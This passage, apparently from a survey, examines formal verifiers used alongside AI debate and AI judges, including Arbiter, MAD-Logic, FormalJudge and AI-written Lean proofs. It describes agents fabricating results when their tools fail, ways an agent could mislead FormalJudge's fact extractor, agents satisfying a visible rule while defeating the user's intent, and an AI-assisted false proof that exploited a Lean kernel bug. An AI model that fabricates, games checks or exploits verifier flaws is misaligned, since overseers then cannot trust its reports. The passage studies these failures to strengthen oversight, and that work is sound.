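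Judging proofs step by step helped more when the researchers planted the errors. They generated 95 proofs with one error each, across 15 subjects, and had GPT-5.5 judge them either step by step or as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Made-up citation | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 95% | 95% |
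| Circular reasoning | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| All | 95 | 94.7% | 83.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement was in catching hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. An unstated assumption is easy to overlook until somebody has to write it down, whereas a wrong number is as visible in a paragraph as in a list of steps. A judge that rejected more proofs overall would also catch more errors. Neither method rejected any of six sound proofs in a smaller test, but six is too few to rule out that explanation. The errors also came from a model that, unlike a debater, was not trained to get them past these judges.

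In the pump argument, suppose A goes from "this pump does not burst" to "this pump may be licensed" and cites the rule about pumps that meet the legal standard. The rule doesn't cover that step, so the missing premise becomes visible. But if A uses "safe" for both claims, each step looks justified. Saldivar and Slivinski say their method cannot detect a term that changes meaning over several steps when each step is acceptable by itself, so an opponent would still have to object.

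The format would combine well with a formal checker. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest improving it by having software verify the computations and Lean verify some applications of theorems. The judge would then examine the citations and the facts taken from the problem. Only the steps sent to a checker would need to be translated into logic.

### Which arguments translate well enough

Models can already translate problems that state all their premises and use each word in one sense, such as rule puzzles, timetables and most textbook mathematics. The poor results on syllogisms came largely from extraction errors by an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and at least once from a doubtful convention about what exists. Newer models would presumably make far fewer extraction errors. For problems of this kind, a debate could reasonably treat a certificate as settling whether the conclusion follows,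 unless the opponent identifies a specific error in the translation.

Everyday arguments that leave premises unstated are harder to translate, but translating them may help a debate most. The missing premise about dogs and fields is harmless, the one about skateboards is doubtful, and the one about pumps decides the case. A translation that states such premises gives the opponent something definite to attack. The certificate is worth little until the judge has looked at the added premises, so the software should show them more prominently than the result.

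Arguments about how to classify or interpret something are hard to translate into logic. Whether a remark is a faulty generalization depends on a judgement that the Lean proofs in *ForEx* assumed. Arguments from evidence to the best explanation are also difficult. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all seven answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, even though its steps were written in ordinary language. A debater could still have a checker verify a calculation inside such an argument, but not the argument as a whole.

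Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement in mathematics from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra suggests that results on ordinary arguments could also improve quickly. Better models will make fewer accidental errors, but they will also be better at writing translations that favour their own side. None of the experiments trained a translator to win an argument. A useful next test would reward one model for getting a judge to accept a slanted formalization and another for exposing it, using arguments whose correct translation experts had already agreed on.

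## Systems that combine solvers with debate or judging

In 2026, developers described three systems that use a solver alongside several language models. Arbiter runs debates about research papers after a solver has checked some of the papers' mathematics. MAD-Logic has models debate how to translate logic puzzles for a solver. In FormalJudge, a judge uses a solver to oversee AI agents, and there are no debaters. The developers tested these systems on different tasks against different baselines, so they are best read as separate case reports. Only MAD-Logic's developers tested their system with the solvers removed and everything else unchanged, and MAD-Logic has no judge.

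### A debate about an economics paper

Arbiter, an open-source tool for auditing research papers, comes closest to a verified debate. vishk23, in *Arbiter*, the tool's documentation on GitHub, reports a run on "The AI Layoff Trap", a 2026 economics paper by Falk and Tsoukalas. The paper claims to prove that excessive automation is inevitable and that only a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes firms pay for the harm they do to others, can fix it. The run had six stages:

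1. A language model read the PDF and extracted 280 claims, tagging each as formal, logical or empirical. It also identified 17 propositions, 10 assumptions and 7 policy claims.
2. It looked for contradictions between the claims and for possible lines of attack.
3. It translated some of the formal claims for Z3 and related tools, which checked them.
4. It designed nine debaters, including a Proponent, a Skeptic, a tax scholar and a macroeconomist, and wrote the rules of debate and a scoring rubric.
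5. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI played the nine roles for six rounds. A gate examined every turn and sent it back for rewriting if it broke a rule. A ledger recorded each attack as open, conceded, rebutted or dodged.
6. Three judges, one from each company, scored the two sides.

The paper's core theorem is that firms acting separately automate more than would be best for them jointly (α_NE > α_CO) when there is more than one firm (N > 1) and a parameter η is below 1. Arbiter tests the theorem with Z3 in the same way as the pump argument, then drops the assumptions one at a time to see which are necessary. N > 1 is necessary because the gap between α_NE and α_CO is zero with a single firm. In another listed result, the gap disappears at η = 0.83, but the theorem implies that with more than one firm it persists whenever η is below 1, so one of the two must depend on further conditions.

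All three judges accepted the theorem, but two found the policy claims too strong. Grok scored the debate 51–39 and OpenAI's model 50–42 for the Skeptic, while Anthropic's model scored it 37–35 for the Proponent. The main problem was the word "only", because a solver can confirm that a Pigouvian tax produces the best level of automation in the paper's model without ruling out other policies. The Proponent eventually conceded that policies that raise η would work too. Arbiter had flagged the tension before the debate began, because the paper also claims that the effect reverses when η is above 1.

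### What the solver checked and what models decided

Most of the decisions in this run came from language models:

| Question | Decided by |
|---|---|
| What does the paper claim? | A model |
| Which formulas express those claims? | A model |
| Do the formulas imply the conclusion? | Z3, sometimes through Knuckledragger, a proof assistant built on it |
| Does a debater's turn break the rules? | A model |
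| Who won? | Three models |

The solver ran before the debate, so only the gate, a language model, checked new inferences the debaters made during it. The project's early package page, *Arbiter*, lists "0 gate violations across 54 turns" among the findings. That number would be zero however badly the debaters argued, because the gate keeps any turn it rejects out of the transcript. The later documentation includes this explanation and adds that the gate required eight rewrites. Neither figure measures how many bad arguments the gate let through.

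The solver's results also need more caution than the early page suggested. It reported that Arbiter, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had proved all 244 problems in the mathematics benchmark miniF2F, with machine-checked certificates for 89.3% of them. vishk23 later audited 202 results that had passed the checker and found that only 33 (16.3%) were valid. Another 38.1% were vacuous, and 14.4% were "trivial tails", presumably proofs of only the easy last step. A language model classified the results, so these figures are approximate. The results probably came from a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, since its pass rate was 82.8% and 202 is 82.8% of 244. But a manual audit of 54 certified results from a second benchmark found that only 7.4% were valid.

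The meaningless-symbol test that Mei and Douglas used on the Fresnel theorem should catch many of the vacuous proofs. Their software withdraws the "verified" status from any proof that still compiles without its real conclusion. It also flags statements that Lean can prove by trivial methods, which might catch some of the tails. They made these checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one.

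The audits make the label "proven" weak evidence until somebody has compared the formulas with the paper, but they covered benchmark problems and don't show an error in Arbiter's proof of the economics theorem. The three judges' agreement also adds less evidence than it seems to. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning auditable, argues that models from different vendors have overlapping training data and strongly correlated beliefs, so their agreement should count for little without new, audited evidence. vishk23 likewise describes the panel as better than a single model but not independent.

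### Two more papers and no control

vishk23 ran Arbiter on two theoretical papers about AI as well. One argues that AI systems cannot keep improving by training on their own output. Before the debate, Arbiter flagged two claims in it as contradictory. According to one, performance collapses under a certain condition whatever the system's architecture, and according to the other, the paper's own hybrid method avoids collapse under the same condition. The Proponent gave up the second claim, and all three judges favoured the Skeptic.

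The other paper argues that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines general intelligence in one place as always matching or exceeding people, and in another as having some chance of solving each problem. The Proponent retreated from the first definition to the second four times. This is the same fault as the double use of "safe" in the pump debate, and a model found it by comparing two passages of English. A solver given only the second definition would not have detected the inconsistency. One judge chose the Proponent, one chose the Skeptic, and one called a tie. The documentation calls this a win for the Skeptic "by plurality", but the Skeptic led only in total score, 144 to 140.

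The documentation also states that Anthropic's judge sided with the Proponent in all three debates, but its table shows that judge favouring the Skeptic by 41 to 28 in the debate about self-improvement. This small mistake affects the argument that disagreement between companies' models is informative.

vishk23 ran each of these debates once, without an answer key, and reports no run with the solver switched off for comparison. No measurement supports the estimate that the tool produces about 70% of a careful reviewer's critique. The judges objected most to overreach in ordinary language, which the same models might well have found without Z3. The solver may still have helped by letting the debaters take the theorem as settled and argue about the policy claims. If so, debaters without it should waste more turns on the algebra, which would be easy to test. The test would also need some debates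 where the formal result was mistranslated, to find out whether the debaters would challenge it or accept it.

### Debating the translation

*Enhancing Complex Symbolic Logical Reasoning of Large Language Models* describes MAD-Logic, a system presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 that uses debate to improve the formalization of problems. Several agents translate a problem into different symbolic languages and debate the translations. Other agents reason in ordinary language, and the two groups then debate the answer.

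According to Papernotes' *MAD-Logic*, a summary of the paper, the three languages are logic programming, first-order logic and SAT. Logic programming suits chains of rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", which makes it more expressive but slower to work with. SAT reduces a problem to true-or-false variables. Solvers handle this form very quickly, but it fits some problems badly. After the agents compare and revise their translations, a separate solver runs on each one.

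A model then retells the solvers' results in English. In every round of the second debate, a model rewrites each agent's account after reading the others, and a majority vote decides the final answer. An agent passes its account on only when it is confident enough and has something different enough to add, which reduced token use by 25%.

The developers removed parts of the system one at a time. With GPT-4, accuracy on three sets of artificial logic puzzles was:

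| Version | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 100% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| Without multi-agent translation | 99.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Without the solver group in the second debate | 95.6% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Without the ordinary-language group | 99.2% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

The solvers clearly contributed most. Debating the translations added up to about four points, and the ordinary-language reasoners added little. *Empowering LLMs with Symbolic Representation and Reasoning* (Cheng, 2026) justifies including these reasoners on the grounds that language models tolerate imperfect translations better than solvers do. These puzzles state all their premises and GPT-4 could mostly translate them, so there were few errors to tolerate. The complete system did much worse on law school admission test questions, getting 53.3% right, against 51.1% for the best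 competing debate method.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from debating. *Debate or Vote* tested similar systems on seven benchmarks and found that a majority vote alone produced most of the gains that developers credit to debate. It models the agents' beliefs during a debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. In that model, another round of discussion changes an agent's belief but does not, on average, bring it closer to the truth. Papernotes lists no version of MAD-Logic in which the same solvers and reasoners simply vote, so the table can't separate the effect of debating from the effect of voting.

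MAD-Logic also uses "debate" in a different sense, since its agents have no sides to defend, gain nothing from exposing one another's mistakes, and don't have to convince a weaker judge. They can correct slips, such as a "not" missing from one of the three translations. But if all three agents read the text in the same way, they will make the same mistake. In the pump argument, they would probably all have used a single symbol for "safe", and their agreement would have made the translation look better than it was.

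A correct proof can also lose the final vote, because a model rewrites each solver's result in light of what the other agents think. That is tolerable when the aim is the best guess at a puzzle, especially since the translation might be wrong. But in a verified debate, a judge should be able to see the original result, the exact formulas, and which of these the dissenters reject.

### A judge with a solver

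After an AI agent finishes a task, FormalJudge checks what the agent did. The usual alternative is to show a language model the record of the agent's actions and ask whether they were acceptable. *FormalJudge* argues that models are bad at keeping track of many requirements at once but fairly good at answering small questions, so it breaks the decision into "atomic facts" that someone could read directly from the record. Ordinary software extracts the facts already in structured fields, such as prices, and a language model supplies the rest. A model also writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny passes the resulting formulas to Z3, which determines the verdict.

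In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge extracts five facts: there is a flight, the total is $750, the budget is $800, arrival is on 16 March and check-in is on 15 March. It then applies two rules:

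- budget: total ≤ limit, so 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- dates: flight → (check-in ≥ arrival), so 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

The trip passes only if both rules hold, so the verdict is "unsafe". A model reading the whole record might easily have missed the one-day mismatch.

The verdict is right, but the second rule is a mistranslation. The user wanted the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival, which requires an equals sign. The formula also accepts any later date, so a booking from 20 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. A solver would not detect this error, and the paper's developers apparently missed it too.

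Z3 also does little here. Once the facts are filled in, it compares two numbers and two dates, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. *FormalJudge* argues that Dafny can prove a property holds for all inputs, whereas code only tests particular cases. This helps when verifying a program, but judging one finished trip involves only one input. Dafny may still help by requiring the model to state its rules precisely.

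### What the 16.6% gain compares

*FormalJudge* reports an average gain of 16.6% over language models judging alone. The gains in its own results table average 17.7 percentage points, a discrepancy it does not explain. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the actions of seven agent models, with and without the formal machinery. Accuracy averaged over the seven agents was:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
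|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (following a user's constraints) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The Python column is the fairer comparison because that judge could also run code. FormalJudge's advantage falls to about 5 points there on VitaBench and 10 on Agent-SafetyBench. It stays at 19 points on Deceivers, but FormalJudge had much more help on that benchmark. Its developers had written 15 questions for the extractor and combined the answers into definitions of several kinds of deception, while the model writing Python had only a short list of things to check. An appendix describes another baseline, in which a model extracts facts and then reasons about them without formal verification. That would have been the best test of what the solver adds, but the results table doesn't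 include it.

Accuracy here means agreement with reference labels, and most of these also came from models. According to the main text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every record three times, and the majority verdict became the label. This method has the weakness that *TRACE* describes in panels of models. But the appendices give other procedures. For VitaBench, the labels came from Claude Opus 4.5 alone, with extra time to think and a ten-part checklist, so the tests partly measured how often Claude agreed with a more careful version of itself. For Agent-SafetyBench, the labels came from the benchmark's annotations, with three models voting on ambiguous cases.

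For Deceivers, the researchers set the labels through the design of the tasks. They gave agents tasks that required reading a file, such as summarizing a briefing on media ethics. The tools worked in the honest version. In the deceptive version they returned an error or an irrelevant file, so an agent that still wrote a confident summary had made it up.

On this benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using FormalJudge detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter model with over 90% accuracy. Without FormalJudge, the accuracy of model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest, because larger agents wrote more convincing fabrications.

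That is useful evidence that small questions can keep a weak judge from being misled by a fluent answer. But the researchers had broken the tools only in the deceptive cases, so much of the evidence of deception was in the tool logs. A judge that only looked for broken tools might have scored well. Spotting "No module named 'networkx'" in a log is much easier than finding a subtle flaw in an argument, and a deceptive debater would be unlikely to leave an error message next to its lie.

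### Persuading the judge through the facts

*FormalJudge* claims "immunity to persuasive manipulation" on the grounds that the verifier uses only facts taken from actions and observations and ignores the agent's explanations. This is true of the Z3 solver but not of the whole system, because the model that extracts the facts reads the agent's own output for 12 of the 15 questions about deception.

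The media briefing shows how this could matter. The tool failed, and the agent wrote a polished policy memo without mentioning the failure. The main rule classifies a record as deceptive if

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ ¬disclosed

Here the first two facts were true, and the third condition held because the agent had disclosed nothing. FormalJudge correctly returned "deceptive", but a model judging the whole record was misled by the well-organized memo.

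Suppose the agent ends the same memo with a vague remark that it draws partly on general knowledge. The extractor's instructions count any apology, or an admission that the answer comes from general knowledge, as disclosure. If the extractor answers "yes" on disclosure, this rule no longer applies, although the memo is still invented. A second rule covers agents that admit a problem and then fabricate anyway, but it depends on the same model recognizing the fabrication. Z3 would combine the extractor's answers correctly even if they were wrong. The agent has to persuade the extractor on only one point, which may be easier than persuading a judge about everything.

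The robustness tests don't settle this. GPT-4.1 inserted violations, such as an exceeded budget or a gradual drift from the user's request, into records of agents' actions, and FormalJudge detected them more reliably than the other methods. The attacks were designed to break the user's constraints unnoticed, but none is described as text written to fool the extractor about a particular fact. All 348 altered records contained a violation, so a judge that rejected every record would have scored 100%.

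The solver's result does not always decide the outcome either. In the VitaBench version, one model produces the Dafny check, another assesses meaning, and a third combines their findings. The paper concedes that most of the remaining errors come from language models misreading the user's intent or the record, which formal verification cannot fix. The evidence supports this concession better than it supports the claim of immunity.

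### Showing agents the rules

The researchers also let the agents try again after showing them the results, including the Dafny rules, the facts that had violated them and an explanation. Over three rounds on Agent-SafetyBench, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.7% to 99.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.3% to 74.2%. With feedback from a judge that reasoned step by step in ordinary language, Claude reached 85.5%. Precise objections seem easier to act on, which would be valuable in a debate too.

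However, an agent that can read the rule can satisfy it without doing what the user wants. If it saw the date formula from the Paris trip, it could move the hotel to 20 March and pass. In the refinement tests, a separate model judged whether each new attempt was safe, so the 99.8% is more than the agent's score against its own specification. But the figure still depends on a model's judgement of behaviour that the agent had revised to get approval.

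Some of the rules are debatable even when the translation is exact. In one case, a user tells an agent to send a customer list to the company's outside marketing agency. The agent does so and mentions afterwards that the file contains names, emails and phone numbers. FormalJudge classifies this as unsafe because the agent did not first warn the user or ask for confirmation. One could reply that the user had already given an explicit instruction and presumably knew what was in a file called `CustomerEmailList.csv`. Others would answer that the user has no right to give away the customers' privacy.

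FormalJudge has no opponent to raise such objections. A debate could add one who may challenge any extracted fact or rule, with Z3 recomputing the verdict after each correction. In the memo case, the opponent would point out that a remark about general knowledge doesn't tell the user that the file was never read. The judge would then have to decide one narrow question about one sentence, and could compare that sentence with the tool's error message.

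## AI-written Lean proofs in 2026 as evidence from practice

People have used formal checkers on AI arguments mostly in mathematics, where AI systems began in 2026 to write proofs faster than experts could read them. A mathematician who receives such a proof with a Lean certificate is in roughly the position of a weak judge in a debate. The argument may be too hard to follow, and the main reason to believe it is that a program accepted it.

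### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The manuscripts are therefore a selection and can't show how often the model's arguments are right. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

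The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that people would probably find more errors.

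Lean would probably have caught the sign error if OpenAI had formalized the argument that contained it. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable, because all three go back to one mistake, and a single mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a manuscript without Lean code.

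The manuscripts with code were not a random sample either. One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes on abelian varieties, a topic closely related to the Hodge conjecture, and Lean's main library does not yet contain the definitions needed to state that conjecture. OpenAI would have had trouble formalizing the paper whether it was right or wrong. Readers may also have searched less carefully for mistakes in papers that came with code. A controlled test would choose manuscripts at random for formalization, then have experts search both the formalized and unformalized ones for errors without knowing which ones Lean had checked.

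### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

The Xena post sets out four questions for anyone told that a proof "is checked in Lean", particularly if an AI wrote the code.

| Question | Example of a failure | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code proves a corollary, not the main theorem | Someone reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | The code works only in an older version of Lean | Run it on a large enough computer |
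| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The proof relies on an extra axiom | List the axioms, or run `comparator` |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | The kernel accepts a false theorem | Run other kernels on the same proof |

A machine can answer the last three, though `comparator` needs a statement that somebody already trusts. The first is harder.

Xena gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 is a counterexample. The definition compiles, but nobody can prove the statement because it is false. A mathematician who can read Lean would spot this slip quickly, and anyone who tried to prove the theorem would run into it. A slip that makes a theorem *weaker* is more dangerous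 because the theorem can still be proved.

Some statements are too long to check by reading a couple of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

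That makes sense for some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would be missing the right one and the theorem would presumably be false. But if a definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial, and a proof would be no evidence that the definition was right.

The OpenAI release has a simpler version of the same problem. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI only published the code alongside the papers and never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

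Compiling the code can be a serious obstacle too. The Xena post describes a review, requested by Anthropic, of the company's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few readers could do this themselves. For those who can, it is safer to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete their files.

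In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, AI agents asked the four questions about 26 Lean files that back claims on their own website. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the agents repaired them. They also found 13 places where the website claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed some cases, but running more kernels would not have exposed any of the 13.

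For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had answered all four questions by mid-November. Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

### Lean's own validation procedure

Lean's developers recommend different checks depending on who wrote the proof. They call a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, mistakes included, and malicious if it tries to mislead. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious. The Lean manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

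1. **Check marks.** The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks appear even if the proof uses an earlier result that is unfinished.
2. **Listing axioms.** The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem and its supporting results depend on. Three standard axioms are harmless. An unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and any axiom that the author added appears under its own name.
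3. **Re-checking.** A separate tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel. This catches code that added a theorem without having it checked.
4. **Comparing with a trusted statement.** The `comparator` tool builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the statement someone wrote beforehand, and can run a second, independent kernel.

The manual reserves the last check for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI". Even after that check, the user must assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and `comparator` work, that no bug affects all the kernels, and that the trusted statement is correct and not misleading.

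The axiom list would be less informative in a debate than in mathematics. A's proof about the water pump relied on three premises, one of them seriously disputed. Because A wrote them as hypotheses of the theorem, Lean would report that the proof depends on no axioms. If A had declared them as axioms, all three would have appeared in the list. The logic is equally good either way, but a judge who saw only the empty list might think A had assumed nothing. Debate software should therefore show hypotheses and axioms together.

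Mathematicians can also be much stricter about assumptions. Rute (2025), advising users on the Lean community's forum, suggested that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By that rule, ten unproved premises would make an argument about a thousand times harder to trust. That may be reasonable for a theorem, which shouldn't need added axioms, but it would rule out most arguments about licensing, medicine or history.

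### The 2026 kernel bug

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no visible gaps, but it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" three days after it was published and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

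The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's normal interface would have rejected the definition, but the proof sent it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested closing that route. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, disagreed because a cheater could also write the stored proof files by hand, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

The false proof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. That bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its code for such definitions was ported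 from it. Using `comparator` did not by itself stop a proof from exploiting the official kernel's bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

With an OpenAI researcher's help, the developers then used a cybersecurity AI to search the kernel for more mistakes. They found and fixed several. nanoda caught all of them, which is a good argument for using a second kernel if its code is truly independent.

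De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. One of the kernels, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee depends partly on that kernel being correct. To guard against faults in the software that builds and runs con-leche, the developers also wrote a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same checking procedure.

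All this makes it much harder to get Lean to accept a false theorem. con-leche checks all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds, so running every kernel on a short debate argument would take almost no time. But one of the largest AI-written proofs is over 50 million lines long, and de Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to such sizes.

The bug is still a warning for anyone who wants to reward AI systems for certificates. An AI helped produce a false proof that passed two kernels. People noticed within days, but the proof claimed to settle a famous open problem, so experts had good reason to examine it. A false step in an argument about a water pump would get much less attention, and a debater that won with it would learn to use the same trick again.

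### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman argues that mathematicians come to know a claim by trying hard to doubt it. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points will fail, and will understand from the attempt why it can meet the circle in at most two. A reader who sees only that Lean accepted a proof has not tried to doubt the claim in this way.

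Friedman also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who traces deduction to a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who believes nothing unless compelled to. Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role by checking proofs. Friedman values this but considers the certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human skeptic. Friedman also objects to people treating OpenAI's problems as solved on the day the papers appeared.

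Most people who trust a Lean proof rely on others to have written the kernel and the library correctly. But their work is unusually open to scrutiny, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, and people have written alternative kernels to test the official one.

Another reply is Miranda's point about Fermat's Last Theorem, that a person only has to inspect the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, that listed its twelve main results and where each appears in the Lean code. Someone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. In software, Donaldson reports that CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has about 32,000 lines of proof but only about 4,000 lines defining the programming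 languages involved.

The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. The check was valuable even to Scholze, who understood the proof best.

The reply works best when the definitions are familiar. The twelve statements are short only because they use terms defined elsewhere, and for the classification of finite simple groups, the reader would have to study thousands of lines before understanding the theorem's statement. The reply also doesn't give the reader the understanding Friedman wants. A debate judge can manage without some of it, since the judge's task is to reach the right verdict. But a judge who doesn't know why a conclusion follows may also be bad at noticing which premise to doubt.

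### What carries over to debate

In mathematics, often nobody is responsible for checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim, so a proof of a famous theorem can appear before anyone has read all of its definitions. In a debate, the opponent has that job and is rewarded for finding a mismatch. In a debate over Lech's conjecture, the opponent would only have to point out that the Lean theorem was Corollary 5.4, and the judge could compare the two statements. An opponent could refute the faulty version of Fermat's theorem with a counterexample of four numbers. An opponent could also point out where a written argument departs from its formal version. Bastounis and colleagues did this for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, but only after a laborious search.

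`comparator` already assumes two parties with opposed interests. Its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes the proof as coming from "a party trying to convince you", while the user supplies the statement. In a debate, the debater has to convince the judge, who may not be able to write the statement in Lean. The opponent could write it instead, but would be tempted to demand something stronger than the question requires. A reasonable compromise is for the debater to propose a statement and for the opponent to accept or contest it before the debater submits a proof. The judge would then have to read formal code, or a plain-English account of it, only when they disagreed.

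In mathematics, a proof of a deep theorem is some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because a mistake in the statement often makes it unprovable. Debate largely lacks this evidence because debaters choose their own premises. A proof that the pump may be licensed, for example, is no evidence that A has defined "safe" correctly.

The greatest difference is Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives it as the main reason for using Lean. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, and experts check its definitions carefully. Two mathematicians who disagree about a theorem on prime numbers both use the library's definition of "prime". The pump debaters had no such library to define "safe", so their disagreement began with the first premise.

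Even mathematicians worry about building libraries too fast. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large coordinated effort but warn that a badly done one would probably do lasting damage. In some other fields, an authority could publish shared definitions. A regulator could define exactly what makes a pump legal, and debaters would then argue only about whether a particular pump qualified. That would not work for words like "harm" or "fair", because the two sides often disagree about the definition itself, and whoever wrote the library would have decided part of the debate in advance. Debaters could write their own definitions for each argument, but the opponent would have to examine every one from scratch, because other people would not have tested them through years of use, as they have with Mathlib's.
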